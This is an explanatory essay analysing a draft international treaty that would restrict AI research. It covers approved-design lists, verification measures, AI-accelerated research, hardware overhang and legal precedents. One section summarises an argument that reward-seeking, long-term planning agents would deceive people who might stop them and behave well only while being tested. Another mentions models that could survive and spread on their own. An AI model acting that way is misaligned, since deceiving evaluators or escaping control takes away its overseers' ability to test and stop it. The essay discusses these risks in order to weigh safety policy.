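Article VIII restricts research as well as training. It covers research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to spread training across many small sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would classify each kind of restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research, and nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on a specific application, such as drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

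### Why the draft goes beyond deep learning

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but think that limits on compute would soon fail without them. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers. A single breakthrough on the scale of the Transformer could undermine the limit just as much, with much less warning.

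Their other reason is that a different approach to AI might catch up with deep learning. They mention connectomics (mapping the connections in a brain), brain-inspired AI, fast genetic algorithms and the older logic-based AI. The draft would let the technical body restrict research on any of these if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. A treaty that covered only machine learning might also encourage researchers to look for a method it didn't cover.

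They expect such approaches to need far less compute than deep learning, so the training thresholds would not catch them. Dormant designs usually have the opposite problem of needing too much compute. The thresholds would easily catch the versions that Kokotajlo described in 2021, since even the small pilot of Neuromorph would take 100,000 times the banned amount. But Cotra's figures for the human brain imply that a person does about 10^24 FLOP of computation while growing up, which is where the ban begins. A brain-like design that learned as efficiently as a child could therefore stay below the threshold. Nobody knows how to build one, but the possibility makes it reasonable for the restrictions to cover approaches other than deep learning.

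### What an approved list does with a dormant design

For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, a list of approved designs handles a dormant design well in principle. Nobody can train the design until someone has made the case for adding it to the list, so the technical body doesn't have to foresee the danger. A list of banned designs would work only if somebody had noticed the danger first.

Whether the restrictions would catch a revived design depends largely on how the technical body compiles the list. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes a review in which inspectors confirm that every algorithm in a training run was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. A published dormant design, such as looped Transformers, which date from 2018, would pass because it is already known. To catch revivals, the technical body would have to approve only methods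 that developers were already using in large models and treat everything else as new, even if it had been published years earlier.

Approval would also have to cover whole designs. A looped Transformer consists of ordinary layers, so an inspector who checked only its components might find nothing unusual. The automatic calculator for opaque serial depth could help because it works on the whole design.

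The list doesn't apply below 10^22 FLOP. AlexNet, AlphaFold and all the experiments in the original Transformer paper would have fallen below that threshold. A researcher with 10^21 FLOP could run a series of tests on a shelved design without telling anyone. The tests would be illegal if the technical body had prohibited that line of research, but no inspector would look at them.

But the researcher could not easily exploit a design that needs scale. The earlier hypothetical design matches its rival at 10^22 FLOP and is 25 times more efficient at 10^27. At 10^24, the largest run the agreement would normally allow, it would be only 3.6 times more efficient. The draft therefore protects much better against designs that become dangerous in huge training runs than against those already dangerous in small ones.

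Some designs, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, involve no training. The draft's definition of AI methods excludes methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting, so the Darwin Gödel Machine would need no approval under the list. Scher and colleagues say the research restrictions should cover better ways of running models, but those restrictions are much harder to enforce than a limit on training.

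### Banning one class of system

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes a narrower ban, which would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. It also proposes strict controls on the resources needed to build them. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, are among its authors.

Cohen and colleagues start with agents that learn to maximise a reward. A capable enough agent can get more reward by taking control of whatever supplies the reward, so it has an incentive to deceive people who might stop it. The researchers argue that long-term planners in general have the same incentive, and that tests are unlikely to reveal it. An agent that plans ahead has good reason to behave well while people are deciding whether to release it, so a regulator couldn't safely let developers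 build the agent first and test it afterwards.

This rule would cover some dormant designs however much compute they used. The Gödel machine fits it almost exactly, since its goal is to maximize the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. OmegaStar, the giant game-playing program on Kokotajlo's list, would probably count too. But a language model that only answered questions would not be covered, even if it reasoned in numbers its developers could not read.

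The boundary is also hard to draw. Developers now routinely give language models tasks that take hours or days, and a fairly small change to the surrounding software can turn a question-answering model into an agent. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take on their own, partly because limits based on training compute miss abilities that come from extra computation while a system runs. Regulators could observe these sequences more easily than an agent's goals, but only after somebody had built the agent. If tests can't show whether an agent is "sufficiently capable", regulators may have to judge it by the resources that went into it, which brings back the weaknesses of compute thresholds.

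### Checking that nobody does the research

A government that gave up a line of research would want to know that its rivals had done the same. Scher's 2026 study lists 28 measures that could help it check.

| Target | Measures | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, spying, interviews, sting operations | A small project leaves few traces |
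| Declared AI organisations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, review before publication | A secret project won't declare itself |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training code for new methods, scanning the text that models read and write | Undeclared chips escape |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Stopping the development or release of AI that can do AI research | A stolen method may be only a few lines long |

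Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find secret projects. For declared organisations, he prefers automated checks that report only possible violations, so that human inspectors don't need to read everything. He guesses that a legal ban would cut frontier AI research to 1–10% of its former level, mainly because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. He calls this figure speculative.

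Small experiments are the hardest to detect. About half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier list needed no more than eight H100s, and the draft lets anyone own twice that many without monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s. Ideas that show a benefit only at scale are easier to police because researchers need larger experiments to confirm them.

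Finding medium-sized clusters may not be much easier. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of each to fail as dangerous AI took less compute. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues think it is unclear whether governments could find a cluster of 1,000. At the chip speed they estimate, 1,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days.

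Some chips are already hard to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips could be traced to a particular company. Of the rest, 1.12 million were in China and 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Untraced chips aren't necessarily hidden, but a thousand hidden chips would be hard to notice among millions.

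The Biological Weapons Convention also gives some reason for caution. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme for two decades. Unlike that convention, the draft AI treaty includes many inspections, but a useful AI project might need only a few researchers.

### When AI does the research

Research restrictions would be easiest to enforce while only a few thousand people could advance the state of the art. Governments could interview those people and notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme. Enforcement would be harder once AI models could do the same work, because a model can be moved across borders without a visa and has no colleagues who might report it, and anyone who steals one can make as many copies as their chips can run.

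Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how easily they could recover from each. He considers five almost impossible to reverse:

- continued progress in algorithms
- new approaches that need much less compute, or that gain ability from longer running
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
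- the release of a model that can survive and spread on its own

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could do enough AI research to produce a directly harmful successor. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running one takes only a few. Even if the developer deleted the model, it couldn't prove to a rival government that no copies remained. Barnett says nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and therefore recommends acting early. This is sensible if the precautions require little sacrifice, but the argument alone doesn't establish how much a government should give up, since the same reasoning would have applied in any earlier year.

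The best public evidence on how far AI has taken over research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

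The speed-up is smaller, at 1.4 times, when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

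Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a model meets it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic agreed that it had, but based this on what it expected from future models.

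These findings undermine an assumption in the draft agreement. In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models didn't obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much just by being run, so governments could leave people free to use them. They added that if a model could do a substantial part of AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models. Given METR's evidence, an agreement signed today would probably need those extra, more intrusive controls.

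METR's evidence is much less informative about a small secret project. Anthropic has enormous compute and many expert staff, and its models may speed up work there that a group with 16 chips couldn't do at all. Such a group would also need access to a capable model, but it could still use one to search thousands of old papers for shelved designs that had become feasible, which takes far less compute than testing them.

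### Does a halt store up danger?

Critics argue that a legally imposed halt would itself create a hardware overhang, because chips would keep improving and accumulating while it lasted. Once the halt ended or somebody broke it, developers could advance much faster than if they had never stopped.

The jump could be large. In the first section's example, the compute a company can afford grows from 10^27 to 10^30 FLOP in five years. If a halt covered those years, every design that needs an amount of compute between those figures would become affordable, and nobody would have tried any of them at full size.

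In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how this growth would affect an agreement between two rival countries. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind the leader. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it can copy less as the gap closes. Compute doubles every six months, so the same secret effort would take only 5.74 months if it began two years into the pause.

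The leader therefore has less and less time to discover cheating and respond. Cheating becomes more tempting, so the countries have to spend more on monitoring to deter it. After 18.9 months, the monitoring in the example costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, and if the cost doubles, the agreement never works. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause, far longer than any of these limits.

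These dates shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because Gan chose many of the inputs to match the AI Futures Project's judgments and assumed others, including how much each country values an agreement. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If both sides keep adding chips, inspectors have to become faster or cheaper just to provide the same security.

One reply is to stop the growth of compute as well. The draft agreement would restrict research on better AI chips and let the United States and China cap production. Even without those rules, companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train larger models. If a company kept its budget constant while chips improved at the recent rate of 1.49 times a year, the compute it could afford would grow about sevenfold in five years instead of a thousandfold. The size of the overhang therefore depends heavily on the agreement's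 hardware rules.

Another reply, from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), is that if a laboratory delays for a year while its compute quadruples, it can then follow its original research schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. In one scenario, a policy of this kind lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

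The result holds only if the laboratory keeps to the old schedule when it could go much faster, and only if safety research is productive enough. Nobody has measured how much a month of that research reduces the risk. Governments could enforce a slower restart by raising the training threshold in steps and reviewing the designs that become feasible at each step. A watch list would be useful for these reviews, but a stepwise restart would work only if the parties ended the halt by agreement. If the treaty collapsed, all the accumulated compute would be available at once.

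### Could a government ban AI research?

American law provides some precedents. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, or "born secret" as lawyers call it, even if a private citizen works it out without government help. In 1979 the government used the act against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge temporarily blocked the article, which the writer had pieced together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule was constitutional.

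The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors to publish or use what they describe in a patent application. Scher and colleagues note that officials have issued hundreds of these secrecy orders for cryptography. The act would cover few dormant AI designs, though, because AI researchers can publish a paper without applying for a patent.

Cryptography also provides the main precedents against such restrictions. US export rules long treated encryption software as a weapon. When Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, the State Department told him he needed an arms dealer's licence. In 1996 a federal district court ruled in his case that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In 2000 an appeals court reached the same conclusion in the case of Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to share encryption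 code with his students and others. The court added that the government could still regulate code because of what it does, given a strong enough reason.

These rulings leave room for some of the draft agreement. A limit on training runs mainly restricts what people do with chips, so it would probably be fairly easy to defend. A ban on publishing or teaching an algorithm would be much harder to defend, and a treaty wouldn't help, because it can't override the First Amendment. American courts are especially reluctant to block publication in advance and expect evidence of serious and immediate harm. For a dormant design, the government would have to argue that something nobody can run yet might become dangerous in five years.

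If a design is already public, a ban on further research could still discourage people from reviving it, but it couldn't make the design secret again. Opponents of the encryption rules printed the algorithms in books and on T-shirts. Nuclear secrecy had an advantage over the encryption rules because a person who knew how a bomb worked still needed uranium or plutonium. Restricting access to AI chips could similarly limit who can build designs that need thousands of chips, but not designs that run on eight.

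### Cost, liberty and lost benefits

Scher and colleagues list many of the objections to their own proposal. The world would give up the benefits of better general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. The United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak military and commercial secrets, and investors who had counted on further progress would lose money. Governments could also misuse the monitoring to control people.

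They answer the last point by comparing it with a world in which companies keep racing. If one company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This argument will persuade readers who think superintelligence is likely and fairly near. Readers who doubt that may reasonably want stronger evidence before accepting definite surveillance to prevent an uncertain danger.

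The number of people affected depends on where officials draw the line. Leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions have basic skills in the field. Researchers in restricted or neighbouring areas might have to report their jobs and be interviewed by American and Chinese officials. Scher's longer list adds monitoring software on work computers, sting operations and lie detectors, although scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening. He warns that governments could use such powers to suppress political opponents or legitimate research. Scher and colleagues also admit their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers.

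Barnett suggests steps governments could take now without halting AI development. They could record where AI chips are, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop better monitoring tools and require companies to report dangerous capabilities. These measures would be far less burdensome than a ban and would make a later ban easier to enforce. Some objections about liberty would remain, because officials could use the records for other purposes.

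A list of approved techniques could also delay safer designs. Suppose researchers found an old architecture whose reasoning was much easier to read than a Transformer's. They would have to ask the technical body to add it to the list before training it with more than 10^22 FLOP, and either the United States or China could veto the change.
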